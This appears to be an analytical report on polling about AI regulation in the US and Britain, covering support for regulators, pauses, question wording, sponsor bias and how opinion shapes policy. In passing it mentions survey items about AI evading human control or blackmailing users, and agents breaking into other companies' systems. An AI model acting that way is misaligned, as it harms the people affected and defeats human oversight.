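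The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development, like that for medicines, instead of self-regulation. *AI Governance*, from Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI policy, reports that respondents preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Shared decisions would still include the companies, so some of the 35% may have thought the shared option sounded muddled.

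One result seems to contradict all of this. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should regulate AI, and the technology industry came first. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports these shares:

- 28% chose the tech industry itself.
- 26% chose state governments.
- 24% chose Congress.
- 11% chose the president.
- About one in ten thought nobody should regulate it.

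In both the Fox News and AIPI polls, about three in five voters wanted government in charge and about a quarter wanted the companies. In the Fox News poll, 61% chose the states, Congress or the president, and 28% chose industry. In AIPI's poll six months later, 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose industry. Industry came first in the Fox News poll only because support for government was split among three options.

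That division matters in the United States, where Congress could stop states from regulating AI. AIPI found that only 16% of voters would do this. Half would let states act until Congress passes a federal law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar states from regulating AI. Trump, however, supports self-regulation. He met tech leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries an ABC News report.

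### A standing body with powers

The highest figure for public support comes from a late 2025 poll of UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies data and AI. Its press release, which appears in MR Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), reports 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". News coverage, such as CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, repeated this wording.

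Parker (2025), an associate director of the Institute, describes the finding differently in *Great (public) expectations*. Parker writes that 89% of the 1,928 respondents said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was "not at all" important. On this description, the 89% endorsed the principle of independent regulation. The government could satisfy it by giving AI duties to existing regulators, such as the medicines regulator, and many respondents might be content with that.

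The figures on enforcement powers seem to come from separate questions. Parker reports that 89% supported a power to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm, 85% a power to remove them from public access, and 82% mandatory safety testing. These powers would belong to "government or regulators", so the answers show that people want somebody to have them, but not whether they would prefer an independent body or a minister.

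NatCen's survey for the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes has a better sample, drawn from a panel that NatCen recruited by random selection. Of the 5,650 panel members invited, 3,513 (62%) took part in October and November 2024. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator, and 58% also chose the companies that develop AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute states in its executive summary that 58% believe "both" should be responsible, but the detailed results don't establish this. Respondents could choose more than one body, and if 58% chose each, the share who chose both could be anywhere from 16% to 58%. The difference matters because it affects whether the public wants shared responsibility or is split between two camps.

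The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. One person may choose the companies because they trust them to handle safety, and another because they want the companies held liable when something goes wrong. The second person probably wants a regulator too. This ambiguity could help explain why adults aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies while people over 55 leaned towards a regulator, even though younger people are hardly more positive about AI in general.

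The regulator had a clearer lead in an earlier wave of the study. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, drew on a survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. An independent regulator was the most common choice, with 41%. By the later wave, support for the regulator had grown, but support for the companies had risen to about the same level.

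Substantial minorities chose other bodies in the 2024 survey. In England, 35% chose international standards bodies and 30% chose an independent oversight committee that includes citizens. In Northern Ireland, 48% chose such a committee. The researchers suggest this might reflect experience with citizens' assemblies or lower trust in other institutions. The samples outside England were small, and the researchers did not test whether these national differences could be due to chance.

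Respondents were more certain about which powers were needed than about who should hold them. In the survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than three-quarters thought it "very important" that public authorities could also monitor risks, develop safety standards and obtain safety information from developers.

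Some British polls name the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot compel companies to do anything. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults online in January 2025, when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% supported making the institute a regulator, 82% mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute, and 71% licensing.

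A newer survey of 2,911 UK adults, taken in December 2025, found much the same. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran it and YouGov collected the data, according to Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports that 78% favoured giving the institute, or a body like it, genuine authority over AI safety. The website presents this under the heading "Independent regulator". A government body with such powers would not depend on the companies' goodwill, but ministers could still direct it unless Parliament also changed its status.

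The most direct question about a standing regulator comes from SCOaPP-11, a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. Researchers from universities in Italy, Denmark and Britain and a South Korean institute asked whether people supported creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Social Europe (2026) reports majority support in every country, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

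The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to between 2024 and 2025 in another. Either way, it ended before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, so these majorities were not a reaction to them. The question also covered a narrower technology than the agents that worry people most now. People who wanted a watchdog for fake images would probably also want one for agents that break into other companies' systems, but the study doesn't show this.

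There is less direct evidence from the United States. It was among the 11 countries where a majority supported an independent authority. In AIPI's poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising the federal government's AI testing office. That would give an existing office a legal basis, but it would not create a regulator that can fine a company or stop a release.

### Whom would Americans trust with the most capable systems?

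RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this question in the most detail. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel, a standing group that answers surveys electronically. They weighted the answers to match census totals for age, ethnicity and education within each sex, and for income within each household size.

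The researchers first asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems, those that match or exceed human abilities, "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of such an entity. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents rated this 6 or higher and 48% gave it a 10.

The 48% is the more informative figure, because a rating of 6 is only just above the middle of the scale. The wording also encourages agreement, because few people would object to a responsible entity overseeing something powerful. A federal agency and a charity would both qualify, so the answers show that people want oversight but not who they think should provide it.

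The next question was, as increasingly capable systems are developed, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents chose one answer from a list in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose one of the other options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support, even though 72% of the same respondents had rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and an equal share had rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

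Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Their data partly support this, because people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the other answers, which suggests that "none" attracted people less interested in the subject. But the phrase also fits someone who has thought hard about AI and trusts nobody on the list. The question asked who should operate the systems, and the list did not include a regulator, so a person who wanted companies to run AI under an independent inspector had no suitable answer and may well have chosen "none of the above".

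The researchers then used a multinomial logit to examine how people's answers varied with their traits. This statistical model estimates how each trait changes the odds of choosing a given option instead of "none of the above" while holding the other traits constant. The traits were people's three importance and concern ratings, along with their sex, generation and household income.

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, with the odds rising by about 23% for each extra point on the monitoring scale. Someone who answered 10 had nearly three times the odds of someone who answered 5. For each point, the odds of choosing the US government also rose by about 12%, while the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. The odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" or a foreign government fell much faster.

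Each extra point of concern about China raised Americans' odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but made no detectable difference to their odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

People who cared about monitoring were not detectably more likely to choose public-private partnerships, but better-off people and men were. Households earning more than $50,000 a year had between 2.5 and 3 times the odds of the poorest households of choosing such a partnership, and men had about 2.6 times the odds of women. The multinational option instead attracted the people who most wanted oversight, so support for the two leading options does not reflect a single preference for cooperation.

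It follows that poorer people and women were more likely to choose "none of the above". This resembles the British finding that laws reassure people with low incomes less. Parker reports that in the 2025 British poll, the groups who most expected AI to harm them, such as older people and those without higher education, also felt least able to influence how the country governs it. If people chose "none of the above" partly because they thought nobody on the list would listen to them, a new regulator would need to win over the people most worried about AI.

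The study has other limits. The short option name "multinational partnership" could suggest a treaty organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the researchers intended, or an alliance of large corporations. Respondents also took the survey before the events of summer 2026, and nobody has published a repeat of it.

### Governments, parties and international bodies

Americans have little confidence in their politicians on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, few adults thought that either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. But in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 51% of voters polled in April said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. The most likely explanation is that voters choose their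 usual party when pressed, but express doubts about both when they can.

Distrust of government is also common in Britain. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, as MR Branding reproduces it, 59% did not trust the government to act in the public interest, 51% did not trust large technology companies to do so, and 69% did not trust social media companies. The poll also found that 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public when regulating AI.

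The evidence suggests that this distrust of government does not lead people to oppose giving it more power over AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that neither trust in government nor political ideology shaped people's preferences for AI regulation. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviews many surveys and concludes that people in the United States and Britain broadly support regulation but trust neither companies nor governments to implement it effectively on their own. An independent body is a natural choice for people who hold both views, which may be why the idea is so popular in Britain.

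The seven-country study also included a choice experiment, in which people chose between imaginary sets of rules that differed in several features at once, so that the researchers could work out which features drove the choices. Respondents favoured safety over innovation, government authority over private authority, and international over national governance, but these preferences varied with what the AI was used for. People favoured government authority over AI used in policing, but had no clear preference between government and private authority for AI used in the workplace. The preference for international governance was modest for both uses and stronger for military AI.

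Other studies find less enthusiasm for international control. Respondents in the 11-country study supported national governance about as much as governance beyond the nation. Those who preferred governance beyond the nation were divided between bodies such as the EU or the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and global institutions such as the UN. In AIPI's poll, 55% of American voters supported coordinating safety standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Fathom asked Americans to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, and full American control of the country's own AI. Coordination was preferred by 49% and American control by 41%.

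The American results are probably compatible. People like the idea of countries working together, and RAND's respondents often trusted a multinational partnership more than their own government. But support falls when the question includes giving up national control, which any international regulator with real powers would require to some degree.

### How firm is the demand?

The most firmly established finding is that people do not want AI companies to have the final say on safety. This holds in both countries, among supporters of both American parties, and in both random and volunteer samples. Support for the power to stop a harmful product is almost as well established, at least in Britain, where two surveys a year apart put it at 88% and 89%. A clear majority of the public wants some outside checks on AI companies.

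Public opinion on how strict the rules should be is less settled. In the 11-country study, support for strictly regulating AI that replaces workers was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit and lowest when the technology also created new jobs. Social Europe reports that these economic effects mattered at least as much as whether people were on the left or the right, even though ideology was the strongest personal predictor of their views. Supporters of regulation might also accept looser rules on frontier models if they saw large benefits from the models, and opponents of strict rules might change their minds after another serious incident.

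The surveys are vaguest about what kind of institution people want. British respondents support an independent authority, a stronger AI Security Institute and powers for "government or regulators", although these could be very different bodies. Americans are divided over whether states or Congress should be in charge, and the most popular answer in RAND's survey was none of the institutions offered. None of these surveys asked whether the president or a minister should be able to dismiss the regulator's head, who should pay for the regulator, or whether it should be able to overrule an elected government. The 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll may therefore include both people who would be satisfied with a unit inside a ministry and people who would not consider such a unit a regulator at all.

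## How far do the results depend on how the question is asked?

The wording of a question matters most when pollsters ask whether to stop building more powerful AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban over mandatory safety standards.

The same people probably answered both questions, because the AI Policy Institute's full results give separate sample sizes for questions that only some respondents saw, and none for these two. If so, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. They need not have changed their minds, because a ban can be someone's second choice.

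The 21% may understate how many people would accept a ban. AIPI described the standards as including guardrails that prevent AI from "evading human control". Voters who doubt that anyone can build such guardrails could not say so, and might prefer a ban to standards that fail.

Other pollsters offered different choices. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options on the pace of AI development, and 30% chose stopping it while 47% chose slowing it down. The headline on CBS News's own September poll was similar, saying that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

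Politico's September poll didn't offer a slowdown as an option. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of its benefits. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans chose the pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% didn't know. If Quinnipiac's and Politico's samples held similar views, about two in five people who want a slowdown will choose a pause when a slowdown isn't an option.

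A ban on superintelligence is a different proposal, because a company could obey it and still release better models. Mousicos reports that 58% of the registered voters in the Bryson Gillette poll opposed companies building superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* puts support at 68% and opposition at 25%. Voters had to accept or reject the two measures together, so the poll can't show how many wanted only one.

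The results line up roughly by how attractive the alternative to a halt was:

| Poll | What people could choose | Share choosing a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, or two other options | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue | 48% |
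| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligence | 58% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Whether to support a pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

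Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to want a halt even when a milder measure is available, and a majority will accept a halt if the only alternative is leaving AI alone. The 68% figure therefore overstates the share of voters who want AI stopped, while 21% understates the share who would tolerate it.

Support for a pause varies much less by country than by wording. Public First put Politico's question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and support ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The countries differed by about 6 points, compared with 47 points between questions in the United States alone.

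### Eight questions about oversight

Support for government oversight depends less on how the question is asked. AIPI asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Five questions were forced choices, and the other three asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal.

The highest figure comes from the easiest question, which asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. AIPI says that most of its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection, but neither option in this one mentions a drawback. In other questions in the survey, AIPI told voters that oversight might bring red tape, slow innovation or give officials too much control. Between 59% and 71% still supported oversight, so the objections did not turn a majority against it.

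A bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release had 71% support, but only 59% supported letting government experts test models for national security risks. Democrats and Republicans supported the company tests equally, at 72%, but 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the government tests. Democrats may have been wary of testers who answer to the Trump administration, in which case their answers depended partly on who was president.

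AIPI ran a similar comparison on data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to keep new data centres out of their community. When the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails, that fell to 38%, and 47% chose that option. The drop was 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

The guardrails in that question ranged from protections against extreme risks to retraining for workers, so the result doesn't show which part persuaded people. Support for keeping data centres out fell less than half as much as support for banning more powerful AI. This makes sense, because safety rules for a model wouldn't reduce a data centre's noise or electricity use.

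Polls that simply ask whether people support or oppose local data centres also get different results. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed in February and March. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found 63% opposed that summer, up from 42% in December 2025. Emerson asked the same question both times, so much of the gap between the two polls may reflect a real change in opinion during the spring.

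### Agreeing, guessing and the order of questions

Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with AIPI's three statements about human control, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with almost any statement, probably inflated those figures. Nobody can tell by how much, because AIPI never asked respondents to choose between a guaranteed off switch and an alternative. A harder question might mention that hospitals or power grids could come to depend on the system that the switch would turn off.

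Acquiescence can't explain everything, because people readily reject some statements about AI. In a survey published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, tested quotations from public figures in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The most popular optimistic quotation, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, won 38% agreement, while calls for careful stewardship did much better. If people were simply agreeing with everything, optimistic and cautious statements would have done equally well.

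Mentioning a drawback often lowers support. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and 57% wanted more government oversight even if AI progressed more slowly. Demand Progress is an advocacy group that favours such rules. Unlike the first question, the second mentions both slower progress and the government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development, so the word "government" may have lowered support more than the mention of slower progress did.

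People also make up opinions as they answer. Rethink Priorities (2023) warned that AI was probably new to most of its respondents and that polls might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey, this is more likely on the question of whether federal or state government should take the lead, where 33% of respondents were unsure. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI.

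Answers can conflict when people rate each option separately, as they rated approaches to AI development in the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 people. In that survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Somebody could want a pause first and heavy regulation afterwards. The answers of people who work in AI are harder to reconcile. Heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, yet 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. They were a small part of the sample, but because respondents could support opposing approaches, the survey can't show which one they would choose.

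The time frame in the question also makes a large difference. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, without giving a date, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within the next 10 years and 22% within the next 50. The two polls used different response scales, but a question without a date also covers extinction centuries from now.

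Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. The full results from Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) list a question about AI helping to build nuclear and biological weapons, or blackmailing users, just before the one about proving systems safe. Anyone who answered in that order had just been thinking about those dangers. AIPI's respondents had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and losing control before they were asked, in question 24, whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, and 56% were more concerned. Pew Research Center got 52% that month from a broader group of adults, so the order seems to have made little difference to that answer.

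### Who pays for the poll

Many of the most detailed polls on AI come from organisations that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) says the institute educates the public about the "urgent need" for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and that a sister organisation lobbies for its agenda. Time describes the institute as a non-profit advocating "a more cautious path". The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and paid for a survey that found support for them.

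A sponsor can usually influence a poll's results without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to ask, what to explain beforehand and which results to publicise. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read a description of superhuman AI before giving their views. According to the description, the technology could plan well enough to "outmaneuver human organizations" and might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description was not one-sided, as it also mentioned that supporters expected enormous benefits. But the answers came from people who had just read an explanation of superhuman AI, which the rest of the public has not.

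Briefing people before asking their opinion can be a fair method if the briefing presents both sides properly. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told its American respondents that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others consider this an overreaction. Such a survey estimates what people would think if they knew more, so it is a poor guide to how they would vote now.

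The clearest example of rival sponsors getting different results is their polling on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute described the bill to Californian voters as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions, and found 59% in favour and 20% against. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency, expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and perhaps drive jobs out of the state. Only 28% of them were in favour, with 46% against.

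Both questions were slanted, but the Chamber's was more misleading. AIPI's left out the objections, while the Chamber's gave a false impression of whom the bill covered. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded almost every small start-up. The two polls were a month apart, and nothing in that month could plausibly have moved support by 31 points.

Advocacy groups also quote selectively from other people's polls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites the December 2025 Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI. It adds that only one in ten wanted the president to regulate the technology, but omits that the most common answer to that question was the tech industry.

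Even pollsters without a cause to promote can write lopsided questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll that offered a choice between getting AI right, even if progress was slower, and rushing development at the risk of mistakes. Getting it right won by 77% to 23%, but the wording favoured that answer because few people want mistakes. Fox's question was better because it gave a reason for moving fast, to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 20% chose that side.

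### Random samples, volunteers and the margin of error

The margin of error AIPI reports shows how much precision its poll lost to weighting. On an evenly split question, a simple random sample of 1,007 voters would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or 3.09 points, but AIPI reports 4.2. The squared ratio of the two margins, called the design effect, is (4.2/3.09)², or about 1.85. AIPI's sample therefore provides roughly as much information as 545 randomly chosen people would (1,007/1.85).

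Heavy weights reduce the effective sample size because they make the result depend on a few people, such as young men without degrees on a panel that has too few of them. The reduction can differ between surveys of the same size. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll from September, also had 1,007 likely voters, but its reported margin of 4.0 points implies an effective sample of about 600.

A small published margin of error doesn't always mean a better poll. Demand Progress reported 2.19 points for 2,000 adults, which is what the formula gives for a random sample with no weighting. With AIPI's design effect, Demand Progress's margin would have been about 3 points. The Future of Life Institute survey's 2.2-point margin has the same problem.

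These corrections matter little for the big disagreements. Support for AIPI's ban differed by 42 points between two questions, ten times the margin of error, and the same sample probably answered both. Doubling the sample would have reduced the margin to about 3 points without changing the gap.

The margin of error doesn't cover any bias from using volunteers either. AIPI recruited its voters through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for online survey panels, and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. But YouGov's panel is also made up of volunteers, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that both panels share.

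In a rough comparison, volunteers answered a question about the pace of AI much as a random sample did. In AP-NORC's September survey, which draws on a probability panel, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked volunteers on web panels a similar question in March and found 57%, 26% and 2%, with 15% not sure. Without the unsure group, Blue Rose's figures become 67%, 31% and 2%. The 7-point gap in the share who said "too fast" therefore probably comes more from the unsure option than from who took part. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters in another September poll said AI was moving too fast.

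Some differences are harder to explain. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question that April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Monmouth polled 805 people and Rethink Priorities polled 2,444, so chance could account for about 4 points of the 15-point gap in support.

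OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and technology leaders published an open letter calling for a pause the same month, so opinion may have changed between the polls. Rethink's respondents also came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and may differ from the public in ways that weighting missed. Fear is a poor explanation for the difference in support, because Monmouth's respondents were more pessimistic about AI but less keen on a regulator. Monmouth described AI to them as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% expected more harm than good, against 31% of Rethink's.

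Another poll on a federal agency, conducted by YouGov for AIPI in August 2023, found 56% support, according to Public Citizen. The Fulcrum reports 74% support for such an agency in a survey that asked about several specific proposals. It is therefore safe to conclude that a majority is in favour, but the size of that majority depends on the poll.

### Messages about AI risk

In the 2023 polls on a pause, YouGov tried three versions of its question, one of which included a short statement of opposition, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities then used more neutral wording. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, where one of YouGov's versions had said more than 1,000, and it briefly explained why other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%. The drop of 7 to 10 points could come from the new wording or from the different sample, because Rethink did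 not run YouGov's version alongside its own.

Since 2022, the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that researches how to communicate about social issues, has studied how Americans think about AI. In an article for The Contrarian, one of its staff argues that some warnings backfire. When politicians describe AI as unstoppable, people conclude that regulating it is pointless. When they describe agents as if they had motives and emotions, people think about punishing or escaping the agents and overlook the companies that built them. The article recommends explaining that people make these products and that lawmakers can regulate the makers, as they do in other industries.

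If that is right, a question about AI destroying humanity could raise fear while lowering support for a regulator. But the article gives no effect sizes, and FrameWorks wants to increase demand for regulation, so its advice needs independent testing. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some evidence against that advice. Around half of its respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, yet a large majority supported heavy regulation. People can apparently support regulation even when they doubt it will happen.

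That survey can't settle the question either, because it did not vary what respondents read. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign respondents to read a message about either inevitable catastrophe or companies and laws, then ask both groups the same forced-choice question about a regulator. They would also have to ask again some weeks later, since a message that shifts answers by 10 points on the day may have no effect by the time people vote.

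## Does public opinion change AI policy?

Majorities in the United States and Britain want someone other than the AI companies to check powerful systems, yet as of December 2026 neither country has a national law that requires such checks. Politicians may be ignoring the public, laws may take longer to pass than the two or three years that the polling covers, or voters may want outside checks but care much more about other issues, such as petrol prices.

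### How opinion reaches lawmakers, and what stops it

Elections are the most obvious way for public opinion to change AI law. Voters can remove a politician whose AI policy they dislike, but they will do so only if AI matters more to them than inflation, healthcare and party loyalty. A small minority whose votes always depend on an issue may therefore have more effect than a large majority who vote for other reasons.

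Politicians also respond to opinions that voters don't yet hold strongly. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress try to guess what would anger people if an opponent or a disaster drew attention to it. A senator who votes to shield AI companies from state law has to imagine the advertisement a rival could run after a serious accident, so the vote can feel risky even when few constituents are following the issue.

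Companies may act before lawmakers do, since a voluntary rule is usually cheaper than a law and can make the law seem less urgent. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members. They treated high membership as a sign that regulation was more likely. The "constitution" that tech leaders signed at the White House to police themselves fits this pattern. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic fits it less well, because Anthropic has also given money to campaigners for stricter rules.

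The main obstacle to public opinion changing AI policy is that voters give the subject little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on subjects that voters ignore, because officials depend on the companies for expertise. Lobbying therefore works best on technical questions, such as the details of AI testing.

A bill in the United States can fail at many stages, and opponents need to stop it at only one. Suppose one has a 70% chance of getting through committee, and the same chance in the House, in the Senate and with the president. If those chances were independent, it would become law only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). They aren't independent, since a popular bill does better at every stage.

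### What political scientists have found

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had changed significantly. A year later, the policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved the opposite way in 22%, and not changed in 33%. When policy did change, it moved with opinion 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That share rose to about 90% when opinion had shifted by 20 points or more.

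Those figures probably overstate how much public opinion influences policy. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects that are already in the news, where politicians have the most reason to listen to voters. A match between opinion and policy also doesn't show that opinion changed policy, since a president or a frightening event can influence voters and lawmakers at the same time.

Christopher Wlezien (1995) modelled the relationship as running in both directions. In *The Public as Thermostat*, the demand that pollsters record is a difference:

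R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they believe they have, and R is how much more they want. Using American data on defence and social spending from the early 1970s onwards, Wlezien found that budgets followed R and that R fell once spending rose.

Suppose people want AI rules of strictness 7 on a ten-point scale and have rules of strictness 2, so that R, their demand for stricter rules, is 5. A modest law that raises the strictness to 5 cuts R to 2, even though people still want 7. If the model holds for AI, the 65% of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little could shrink quickly after a fairly weak law, which gives campaigners for a strong regulator some reason to worry about getting a weak one.

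In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page estimated that middle-income citizens had almost no independent influence on US policy. They took 1,779 proposals that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each within four years. In their statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for citizens at the 90th income percentile, 0.56 for organised interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income citizens, which was indistinguishable from zero. Even proposals that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time.

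Critics accepted the data but disputed what they showed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the model could understate the influence of average citizens, partly because the two groups' views are so closely related. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

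The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it does little to weaken the finding that popular proposals often fail. That finding is more relevant to AI because richer and poorer Americans don't seem to disagree about outside checks on AI.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies and found that a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it. But state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The two matched more often on issues that got more public attention and in states with more professional legislatures.

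On these figures, a proposal with clear majority support has perhaps an even chance of becoming law, and its supporters can reasonably expect to wait several years. Worry about AI jumped in 2023, so the lack of a federal law at the end of 2026 is disappointing for supporters but not unusual.

### Four AI cases

The 2023 jump in worry about AI is the closest thing to a test of Page and Shapiro's method. Pew Research Center had recorded the jump by August, and in October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Page and Shapiro would have counted this as a match, but warnings from scientists and executives that spring may have influenced both the public and the White House.

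Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when Pew's figure had hardly changed, so a shift in opinion on AI can't explain the reversal. The 2024 election can explain it, but CBS News (2026) attributes Trump's victory largely to economic issues, and people who voted for him because of prices also got his AI policy.

Public opinion fared much better six months later. Allies of the industry had added a clause to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, and in July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote was far more lopsided than any poll. The AI Policy Institute later found that 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, equivalent to about 16 senators.

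Opposition to the clause in the Senate was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise between Republican senators had collapsed shortly before the vote, and once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it on record. Governors and child-safety groups had also lobbied against it. Still, the vote is good evidence that politicians anticipate blame, because the question was simple, the vote was public, and support for the clause would have been easy to attack in a campaign advertisement.

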